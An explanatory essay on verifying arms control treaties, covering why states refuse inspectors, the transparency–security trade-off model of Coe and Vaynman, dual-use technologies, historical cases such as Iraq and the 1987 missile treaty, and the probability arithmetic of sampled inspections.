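# Verification in arms control treaties when parties resist inspection

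## What verification is and why states resist inspection

In an arms control treaty, states promise to limit certain weapons or give them up. The promise does little to reassure a rival who cannot tell whether it is being kept, so most treaties also set out how the parties may check on one another. Checking can mean letting foreign officials inspect missile bases, laboratories and factories, which some governments have refused to allow. States have still signed treaties without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspectors, and other treaties rely on satellites or on what each state reports about itself. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, because data centres also hold secrets.

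### A limit of 100 missiles

UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Monitoring is only the gathering. Enforcement, which is what the other parties do about a violation, comes after the judgement of compliance and is not part of verification. Other writers define the term more narrowly or broadly. Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, uses "verification" only for the political judgement, though he grants that most people use it for the monitoring as well. Amy Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, includes the response to a violation as the last part of a verification regime.

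Suppose two rival states agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each. The treaty has to define what counts as a missile, including whether to count one in a warehouse or one without a warhead. Until the parties agree on that, nobody can tell whether either side is within the limit. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 between the United States and Russia capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 without an agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Woolf points out that each side declared the number it wanted to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

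Monitoring can begin once a definition is in place. One state's satellites photograph the other's bases and show 97 missiles in their silos, plus six long shapes under canvas in a railway yard. To turn this evidence into a finding, analysts compare pictures from different days. They decide that two of the six shapes are the same missile, photographed twice, and that another is a fuel tank. That leaves four missiles in the yard, for a total of 101.

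A count of 101 missiles does not by itself prove a violation. The extra missile might be a decoy, or it might be on its way to be scrapped under a clause that permits it. It might also be a deliberate test of how closely anyone is looking. Woolf describes deciding whether there is a violation as political rather than technical, because analysis always leaves some uncertainty and leaders must decide whether it matters. If they conclude that the other side has cheated, they can raise it privately or in a commission set up under the treaty, build more missiles of their own, or leave the treaty.

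States, rather than inspectors, usually judge whether a treaty has been violated. Ifft writes that in the American–Russian treaties an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep visits civil and partly because the team sees only one place at one time, and judging a violation may require evidence from elsewhere. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), written by sixteen government experts, likewise says that international bodies may collect and assess information, but that states have the final responsibility for judging compliance. Some states are not equipped to make that judgement. Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia is to make an informed decision about technical activities alleged in Iran, and notes that many smaller states rely on the treaty organisation's governing council instead.

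Even a clear finding of non-compliance may not lead to a response. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Neither had acted by the time Ifft wrote.

### Four arrangements

Treaties differ mainly in where the evidence comes from, and so in what they ask of the state under scrutiny.

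- No verification: the state gives its word and nothing more.
- Observation from outside: the state puts up with foreign satellites, seismographs and radars, and in some treaties promises not to interfere with them or hide from them.
- Declarations: the state reports its own relevant sites, stocks or activities to the other parties.
- Inspection: the state admits foreign inspectors, either to declared sites under a regular schedule or selection rule (routine inspection) or, at short notice and at another party's request, to any site where that party suspects a violation (challenge inspection).

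The sensors in the second arrangement are usually called national technical means, which are a state's own equipment, used without entering the other's territory. UNIDIR notes that the term is also a euphemism for everything an intelligence service knows, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. States would run these systems with or without a treaty, as Woolf observes, so a government that accepts observation from outside its territory gives up less than one that admits inspectors.

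Many treaties combine these arrangements. A declaration gives inspectors a list of places to visit, and a satellite image that does not match the declaration gives them a reason to ask questions. States also use confidence-building measures alongside all four arrangements. These measures are often voluntary, and they make a state's conduct easier to understand without testing whether it complies. For example, advance notice of a military exercise typically prevents alarm but provides no evidence about forces that stay at home.

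### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration can be correct and still mislead because it is incomplete. Suppose one of the two states declares 98 missiles at four bases, and inspectors visit the bases and count 98. The declaration is correct. But if the state keeps another 20 missiles in an undeclared tunnel, the declaration is incomplete, and the true total of 118 breaks the treaty. More visits to the four bases would not reveal the hidden missiles, however careful the inspectors were.

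For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material and plants that states declared. In 1991 they uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been inspecting the declared sites all along. Since then the agency has held that it is entitled, and indeed obliged, to check that what states declare is complete as well as correct, as it stated in a report to its board (IAEA, 2013). According to its training material, the IAEA checks correctness to show that no declared material has gone astray, and completeness to show that no undeclared material exists. The IAEA's safeguards glossary says that the effort to check completeness better began in 1993 and led to a model protocol in 1997, under which states supply more information and grant wider access.

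Of the two, completeness is much harder to establish because it requires proving that something does not exist. Inspectors who find nothing may have gone to the wrong site or arrived in the wrong month, and Ifft adds that they may not have interviewed the right people. He also warns that taking this reasoning to the extreme would make it impossible to settle any compliance question. The IAEA's glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible and that the agency aims for credible assurance.

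### Why states refuse inspectors

Military secrecy is the most familiar reason states resist inspection. UNIDIR notes that inspectors who come to a base to count one weapon may see others that the treaty does not cover. Even the weapon they came to count has features that no treaty limits. A missile's location helps an inspector confirm compliance, but it would also help an enemy target the missile. Alex Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks how adversaries can share proof that they comply without making themselves more vulnerable to espionage. Political scientists have also formally modelled this transparency–security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may expose the inspected state to spying or attack.

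Managed access is a partial remedy, a set of rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors still find out what they need to know. The host may cover equipment, switch off certain computers or keep inspectors to designated areas. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal sensitive design details.

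Companies also have secrets, and arms control can reach them because some of their technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry can make biological weapons, so a treaty on such weapons has to cover more than army laboratories. According to UNIDIR, firms fear that inspections will expose proprietary information, attract bad publicity simply because a visit took place, and take up staff time. These fears may be greater than the actual harm. UNIDIR reported in 2003, six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, that the chemical industry's experience with inspectors had been good.

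Sovereignty is a different kind of objection because a government can raise it even when it has nothing in particular to protect. In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly asked for verification methods that do not "unduly interfere with the internal affairs of other States", and many treaties let the host state object to individual inspectors. The objection was still current in 2020, when the United Nations circulated a reply in which Australia, though otherwise supportive of verification work, acknowledged concerns about sovereignty, security, safety and proliferation.

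A government may also fear that inspectors will find too little. If a state owns 40 missiles but its rivals believe it has 100, an honest count would show that it is well within the limit, but also that its rivals had overestimated it. Weisiger suggests that a nuclear crisis over Ukraine might persuade Russian policymakers that American uncertainty about their arsenal works in their favour. He adds that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security where forces are relatively small. With only 40 missiles to hit, an attacker who knows where they all are may hope to destroy them in one strike.

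Some states also refuse inspection because they are cheating. UNIDIR says that an effective verification system may put off a small number of states, including those that do not intend to honour the treaty and those that fear the intrusion. The two groups look much alike from outside.

### What a refusal shows

A state that is violating a treaty has good reason to cite sovereignty or military secrets when it resists inspection, because honest states cite them too. Other governments still tend to take a refusal as a sign of guilt. UNIDIR says that parties may regard refusal of a challenge inspection as an admission of non-compliance, and experts in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs report warn states that reluctant participation can raise suspicion.

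How much suspicion a refusal justifies depends on how often honest states also refuse. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 10 are cheating and all 10 refuse inspection. If 30 of the 90 honest states also refuse, cheats account for only a quarter of the 40 refusals. If just 5 honest states refuse, cheats account for two-thirds of the 15 refusals. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of cheating when honest states can accept inspection with little harm to themselves. This is an argument for managed access, which lets a state shield its legitimate secrets and so leaves it fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

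Iraq shows how badly outsiders can misread a state, both by missing a weapons programme and by suspecting weapons that are not there. Before 1991 it admitted IAEA inspectors to its declared sites while running a weapons programme elsewhere. After UN inspectors left in December 1998, Iraq kept them out for nearly four years, which several governments took as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. Ifft recalls that Washington had promised to give UN inspectors incriminating information before the invasion but failed to do so, either because it withheld some of the information or because there was none.

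Open societies also resist inspection. Woolf notes that the agreements of the 1950s and 1960s gave nobody access to American or Soviet territory. The two powers accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica and on the Moon, where neither had military forces to hide. In 2010, after the United States and Russia had agreed on a new treaty with inspections on both sides, some critics in the American debate asked whether Washington would learn enough about Russian forces, and others asked whether Russia would get too much access to American ones. The Senate approved the treaty despite these concerns. But in 2001 the United States had rejected outright a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

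Even states that propose inspection can resist it, because the inspections they propose usually apply to them too. UNIDIR describes a rule of reciprocity: each party wants the greatest possible access to the others' affairs but can expect it only if it grants equal access to its own. A government may press for intrusive inspection for years and then object when the other side agrees.

Parties that cannot agree on access can still conclude a treaty. The UN experts advise that states which cannot verify an agreement with confidence may consider going ahead by other means. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) similarly argues that where effective verification is out of reach, the United States should admit it, and may still pursue the agreement if it serves American interests. How much detection is enough has long been disputed, and the main treaties set very different standards.

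| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Type of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (use of chemical and biological weapons) | 1925 | 1928 | None in the text |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water) | 1963 | 1963 | Observation from outside |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Interim Agreement on Offensive Arms | 1972 | 1972 | Observation from outside, with a pledge not to interfere or conceal |
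| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1975 | None in the text; confidence-building reports added later |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections |

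## When inspection threatens the inspected state

Military secrecy is one of several reasons a state may turn inspectors away. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it is also the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons at all.

By Coe and Vaynman's figures, the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. If two rivals can foresee roughly where an arms race will leave them, they could agree on that result in advance and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman accept that states have this fear but think it explains too little, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look. A rival with enough access would notice cheating at once and could respond, so the deal would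 not depend on trust. They therefore ask why states do not grant each other that access.

### Too little access and too much

An arms control deal must give the monitoring state a good enough chance of catching violations, or the other side will cheat. But the evidence that proves compliance can also help an attacker. If inspectors learn too much, their government may decide that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons aimed at the weak points they found, than to keep the deal. Inspectors therefore need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman claim that in many cases no level of access meets both conditions.

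In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches it. In each round, the watching state either makes an offer on whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an invasion. The other state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept any offer and whether to spend money on arming, which may fail. The watching state then receives a signal that can miss arming but never gives a false alarm. Allowing monitoring makes the signal more reliable and may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war.

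A deal without any inspectors is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what a cheat gains from having the new weapons, compared with what it gets if its rival catches and punishes it. The cost of arming is k, and δ, which is below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the loss a cheat risks times the chance of suffering it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. A deal with inspectors has to meet much the same condition, with a higher τ. It also has to leave both states better off than if they abandoned it, which is harder when the inspectors have made an attack more attractive.

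In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state whose rival broke the deal would be no worse off than if they had never made one, and both would save money until then. The obstacle is therefore that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore anything else its inspectors learn.

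The model also helps interpret a refusal of inspection. When there is no deal, the state stays closed to inspection even though its rival knows it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix that this secrecy protects the state in a future conflict but does not hide its intentions.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has promised to build no more missiles and its rival wants to check. In this example, with invented numbers, the state would gain 60 points if it built more without being caught and lose 40 if it was caught. Cheating breaks even when the chance of detection is 60 per cent, since 0.4 × 60 equals 0.6 × 40, so the rival needs a chance of detection above 60 per cent to deter cheating.

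The rival's satellites give it a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation. Inspectors would raise that chance, but they would also learn things that would help the rival in a war. The rival values the deal at 16 points and, with no inspectors in the country, an attack at 10. It will keep the deal as long as an attack is worth no more than 16.

Inspectors reveal more when the missile factory shares a base with the army's command post. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection then raises the value of an attack by 2 points, compared with 1 point when the factory stands alone.

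| Chance of detection | Deters cheating? | Value of attack: factory stands alone | Value of attack: factory shares a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | No | 12 | 14 |
| 50% | No | 13 | 16 |
| 60% | Breaks even | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | Yes | 15 | 20 |
| 80% | Yes | 16 | 22 |

At the stand-alone factory, any level of access works if it gives a chance of detection above 60 per cent and no higher than 80 per cent. At the shared base, no level of access works, because an attack becomes more attractive than the deal once the chance of detection passes 50 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating.

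Better satellites could make the second deal workable by raising detection from outside the base above 60 per cent, so that nobody had to enter it. Inspectors could also use methods that reveal less about the command post. If each 10 percentage points of detection then added only 1 point to the value of an attack, the shared base would be as easy to inspect as the isolated factory. The example is simpler than the model, in which the rival can also make cheating less tempting by offering better terms.

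Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for states that keep other secrets at the same sites. They compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, but bomb-making could go on at many military bases and might look like tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors checking the second ban would have to see far more.

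### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differ in period, weapons and states involved. For each, they used archives and histories to find out how tempting officials thought cheating would be, how much those officials could detect from outside and what they feared inspectors would expose. They then compared these judgements with the agreements that states did or did not make. The arms races in these settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though nobody knows how much of that spending better inspections would have prevented.

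In Iraq, observation from outside was inadequate. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme from both American intelligence and the IAEA, and it concealed most of its biological weapons work for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Only very thorough inspection could have satisfied the United States, which was also helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

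Captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. This is good evidence, because they were not talking for a foreign audience. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the trade-off was Iraq's only reason to refuse inspections, however extensive. That is doubtful because, by their own account, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have hindered this. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, to show that thorough inspection was feasible, but it worked under an American occupation, with Saddam's government gone.

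The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to measure from abroad. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones. Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces, as Allied teams had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and France insisted on inspection. Britain objected. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the minister responsible for the navy did not want other countries to see what he called the "bareness of the cupboard".

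This case supports the general idea but doesn't fit the model as well. In the model, the inspected state fears that a rival will exploit what it learns. British ministers also worried that France, a friend, would discover how weak Britain was and stop believing the British promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to protect France from German attack. American fears that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines are closer to what Coe and Vaynman describe.

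Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missile forces and admit inspectors to confirm it. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want such inspections in their own factories either. By 1972 satellites could count Soviet launchers, and the two sides agreed to limit launchers without using inspectors. But the balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, so a freeze would have kept it behind the United States with or without inspections.

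Their comparison of two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles is stronger. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles, which moved on mobile launchers, often at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, and nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The 1987 treaty instead let each side, for a set period, monitor the gates of one of the other's factories and make shorter visits to other sites. The Soviet factory made the permitted SS-25 missile, which looked much like the banned SS-20 from outside. An X-ray device at the exit measured the missile's second stage, so inspectors could tell the two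 apart without opening the canister.

Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about forces in Europe, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. Some of the secrecy had served more to spare generals embarrassment than to protect the country from attack. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspection had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

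All this evidence depends on knowing what officials believed, and their public positions are not a reliable indication. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. Internal records are more reliable. In a 1951 estimate, for instance, the CIA weighed Soviet concealment against the exposure of American secrets and recommended limiting inspections for that reason. Far fewer Soviet records of this kind are available, so the theory is better supported for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

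### Technologies that are hard to check

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off most severe. They point out that almost all military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. They look at two properties instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how fast it could be converted. Battleships do not look like cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to be higher when the technology is cheap to adopt. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology also learn about other weapons, many bases and commercial products, because similar equipment is used there.

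When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to see more, and if integration is also high, each visit reveals more sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect it to be the worst for arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell from civilian** | Few obstacles to agreement. Long-range missiles after 1970; satellites before 1970 | Observation from outside, or inspections with tight limits. Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
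| **Military use hard to tell from civilian** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections. Nuclear and chemical technology | The dead zone. Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, biotechnology since 1953 |

They tested this on every type of weapon or weapon platform that modern states have used to arm themselves, which they counted as 24. Because some technologies changed category over time, this produced 29 cases. For each case they graded both properties as high or low, then examined whether states had reached agreements, how they monitored them and what had troubled the negotiators. Sixteen were easy to recognise but had many uses, and six were hard to recognise but had few. Five fell into the dead zone because they were hard to recognise and had many uses, and only two had neither problem.

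Space technology is their most useful case because it moved from the easiest category to the hardest. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American analysts thought they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, contains no procedure for inspecting satellites there. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and new spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted it was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. Later talks failed too. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help with verification but could expose sensitive information.

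Arms control can still work when a technology's peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart, as with nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the rest of the country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection and saw some advantage in letting Moscow confirm that their country was not building a bomb.

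The Biological Weapons Convention is one awkward exception in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because the treaty has had serious verification problems. That is fair if the theory is about agreements that states can verify. But they also write that the combination should "doom arms control agreements", and states did agree to ban biological weapons.

The rest of the evidence is suggestive but limited. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the technology ratings themselves, and rating each technology only as high or low hides much variation. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. The 1972 missile agreement also has two competing explanations. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress that military missiles had come to look different from space rockets, with missiles in underground silos and space rockets on large,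 well-known launch sites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, although they left microprocessors out of their study because a chip is only a component of a weapon.

### Rivals with opposed aims

Some critics think inspection is secondary. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, that their weapons serve this purpose, and that no treaty can reconcile such aims. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States, for example, could easily reach an agreement with Britain but has no use for one. Trachtenberg adds that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear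 forces after signing the 1972 treaty on missile defences and repeatedly cheated on its agreements.

Coe and Vaynman would reply that hostile states have just as much reason to save money, provided they can watch each other. History gives this some support, since the same rivals, with the same political aims, have often agreed about one weapon but not another. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s but not bombers. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The difficulty of inspection explains these differences more easily than opposed aims do.

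Trachtenberg's objection still exposes a gap in the model, which assumes that both states know what each would gain or lose from a conflict. Real governments may disagree about that, and if each expects to win an arms race, they have no agreed result to settle on in advance. They may also want different things from a treaty. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three goals (disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side) and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in 1972. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state determined to gain superiority should prefer to do so at less expense. But its rival would have to consent to being inferior, and might prefer to risk a race.

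Trachtenberg's interpretation can also apply to Iraq. No inspection report could have settled Iraq's dispute with the United States while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam's regime.

Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the decline of nuclear arms control partly on domestic politics that punish compromise, along with new technologies and competition among more than two powers. Coe and Vaynman regard domestic quarrels mainly as a symptom of the risks of inspection. They argue that hawks reject a treaty because they doubt it would catch cheating, and that leaders could adopt whatever monitoring the hawks demanded if access carried no risk. This is a persuasive account of senators whose real worry is cheating, but it does not explain opposition from politicians who would reject any concession to an enemy because their voters would.

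Vaynman finds in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in a rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, also tends to make agreements more likely. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure, and may then risk a treaty if it includes intrusive monitoring. She opens with the 1987 missile treaty, when Washington was still unsure about the new Soviet leaders and Moscow was studying President Reagan's troubles at home.

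Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her broad count includes demilitarised zones and terms imposed on defeated countries. Not all the agreements date from friendly periods. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) say the superpowers negotiated the 1987 treaty amid tense relations, while those of 1972 and 2002 came in calmer times. They add that Soviet violations of earlier treaties did not stop the United States from negotiating new ones. An issue brief from the Atlantic Council (2026) likewise argues that formal treaties remain useful despite deep mistrust. These examples suggest that enemies can reach agreements, but they do not show how often tension prevented one, because a list of signed treaties leaves out negotiations that failed or never began.

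### Access that reveals less

The model treats access as a single quantity, so inspectors with more access learn more about everything. In practice, two procedures can be equally good at detecting a violation but reveal very different amounts about other things. The X-ray device at the Soviet missile factory and managed access both rely on this difference.

Coe and Vaynman's theory can accommodate this, because a better procedure makes the trade-off milder, as in the worked example when inspectors learnt less about the command post. But the theory becomes harder to use for prediction, since a trade-off that looks hopeless may become acceptable once someone designs the right instrument. In 1983 the superpowers saw no acceptable way to inspect each other's missile factories, but by 1987 they had one. States can also discover that they need less access than they thought. Egel and Vaynman describe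 joint American–Soviet experiments that led both sides to revise their views of what instruments could show about nuclear tests.

The states could also have a third party conduct the inspections, tell each side whether the other is complying, and keep everything else secret. If the third party kept its word, the trade-off would disappear. Coe and Vaynman note that both states would have to trust it to report any cheating and to keep spies out. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

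## How much detection is enough

In the missile factory example, a deal needed a chance of detection above 60 per cent. Governments rarely have such a target. They cannot measure how often they miss violations, because missed violations leave no record, and they disagree about how much cheating they could tolerate. American officials set the standard in words rather than numbers, requiring verification to be "adequate" in the 1970s and "effective" in the 1980s.

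### Adequate and effective verification

The idea of adequate verification grew out of talks with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles. In *Letter From President Nixon* (1969), Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, that he would accept limits on American forces only if he was sure of detecting Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He did not expect complete certainty, but he wanted any remaining doubt to be reasonable, and he would decide himself whether it was. He also wanted evidence of both Soviet compliance and violations that he could show the public, because he feared that Americans would otherwise quarrel over whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

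Supporters of SALT II, the missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, made a similar argument. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University wrote for a mock Senate hearing, calls verification adequate if timely discovery is likely enough to deter a significant violation, even if some technical breaches go undetected. Les Aspin, then a congressman, claimed in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) that American surveillance already met this test because it could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by breaking the treaty. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, applied the standard after the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran. The New York Times reported in April 1979 that he thought the country would need about a year to recover enough capability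 to verify SALT II adequately, which he distinguished from recovering everything the stations had provided.

The Senate never approved SALT II, and doubts about verification were part of the debate. The Congressional Research Service (1982) concluded from that debate that any later treaty would need adequate verification for political as well as military reasons.

The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard of verification. Eugene Rostow, who ran its arms control agency, objected to treaties that produced ambiguous evidence, because such evidence raises suspicion even when the other side can explain it. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes "effective" as a more stringent test than "adequate" and says that in practice it meant emphasizing on-site inspection.

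Paul Nitze, the administration's senior adviser on arms control, defended the new standard in a speech in December 1987, a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A copy of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. The only inspections that offered any hope of ruling that out were "anywhere, any time" inspections, which Washington had by then stopped demanding. But he argued that a hidden missile would have little military use, because the Soviet Union could not test it, train troops to operate it or maintain a base for it without being detected.

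Nitze's test is very close to Nixon's. Both men wanted warning in time to act, and neither demanded certainty. SALT, however, relied on observation from outside, while the 1987 treaty added inspectors. "Effective" verification therefore tightened the requirements for gathering evidence more than it reduced the amount of cheating a treaty could tolerate.

Both standards also leave open how large a violation must be to be significant. Officials who accepted Nitze's definition could still disagree about whether the treaty met it. According to a newspaper clipping that cites unnamed sources, in the same CIA file, some Pentagon officials thought the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with a substantial hidden force. Moscow had declared 650 SS-20 missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was higher, and the defence secretary reportedly asked the agency's director to reduce it.

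### Inspecting a sample of sites

The size of a violation also affects how easy it is to find. Suppose a state lists 50 sites and is breaking the treaty at 2 of them. Inspectors can visit only 10, which they choose at random. One illicit site escapes inspection with a chance of 40 in 50. If it does, 39 of the remaining 49 sites will also go uninspected, so the other illicit site escapes with a chance of 39 in 49. The chance of missing both is

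(40/50) × (39/49) = 0.64

and the chance of finding at least one is 36 per cent. In general, with N listed sites, d of them illicit, and n inspections, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To reach 90 per cent in this example, the inspectors would have to visit 34 of the 50 sites.

| Sites inspected, out of 50 | Chance of finding at least one of 2 illicit sites | Chance of finding at least one of 10 illicit sites |
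|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 69% |
| 10 | 36% | 92% |
| 20 | 64% | Over 99% |
| 34 | 90% | Over 99% |

Ten inspections would probably expose a state cheating at 10 sites but would probably miss a state cheating at 2. That may be acceptable under a standard that requires detecting only significant violations, provided that 2 sites cannot produce anything significant.

Inspectors can also return every year and draw a fresh random sample of 10. If the 2 sites remain illicit, the chance of finding at least one rises to 90 per cent over five years. Whether five years is soon enough depends on how quickly the violation would become dangerous.

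These figures assume that the list is complete, since visits to listed sites will not find an unlisted one. The formula also assumes that inspectors who enter an illicit site will recognise it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of success with 10 visits falls from 36 to 19 per cent.

The inspected state may also interfere with the sample. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, RAND Corporation mathematician Dresher (1962) warned that a state might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw, such as weapons from an assembly line or the earth tremors that inspectors would investigate under a nuclear test ban. A state that learns which sites the inspectors have chosen may also have time to clear them.

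Sampling is harder still when a treaty limits a weapon but doesn't ban it. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move its new MX missiles among a much larger number of shelters, so that the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack. Soviet satellites could then check the number of missiles by looking into a random sample of opened shelters. In a study for the Pentagon, *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (1980), Berinati and Henry compared ways of choosing that sample.

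*The politics of verification*, part of a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the same count could appear to confirm both compliance and cheating. Suppose a country has 1,000 shelters and is allowed 100 missiles, but the other side suspects it has 120. If inspectors check 50 shelters, they should expect to find 5 missiles if the country is keeping to the limit and 6 if it has 120. Luck alone will often change the count by 2, so a suspicious government and a trusting one could each find support in the result. Under a complete ban, finding a single missile would prove a violation. Nitze cited this difference as a reason why the planned treaty to limit, but not ban, long-range missiles needed more kinds of inspection than the 1987 treaty.

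### Combining sources

States seldom rely on one source of evidence. Suppose satellites have a 30 per cent chance of revealing a violation, intercepted communications 20 per cent and inspectors 25 per cent. Adding these figures gives 75 per cent, which is too high because two sources will sometimes catch the same violation. The correct method is to multiply the chances of missing it:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

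The three sources together therefore have a 58 per cent chance of revealing the violation.

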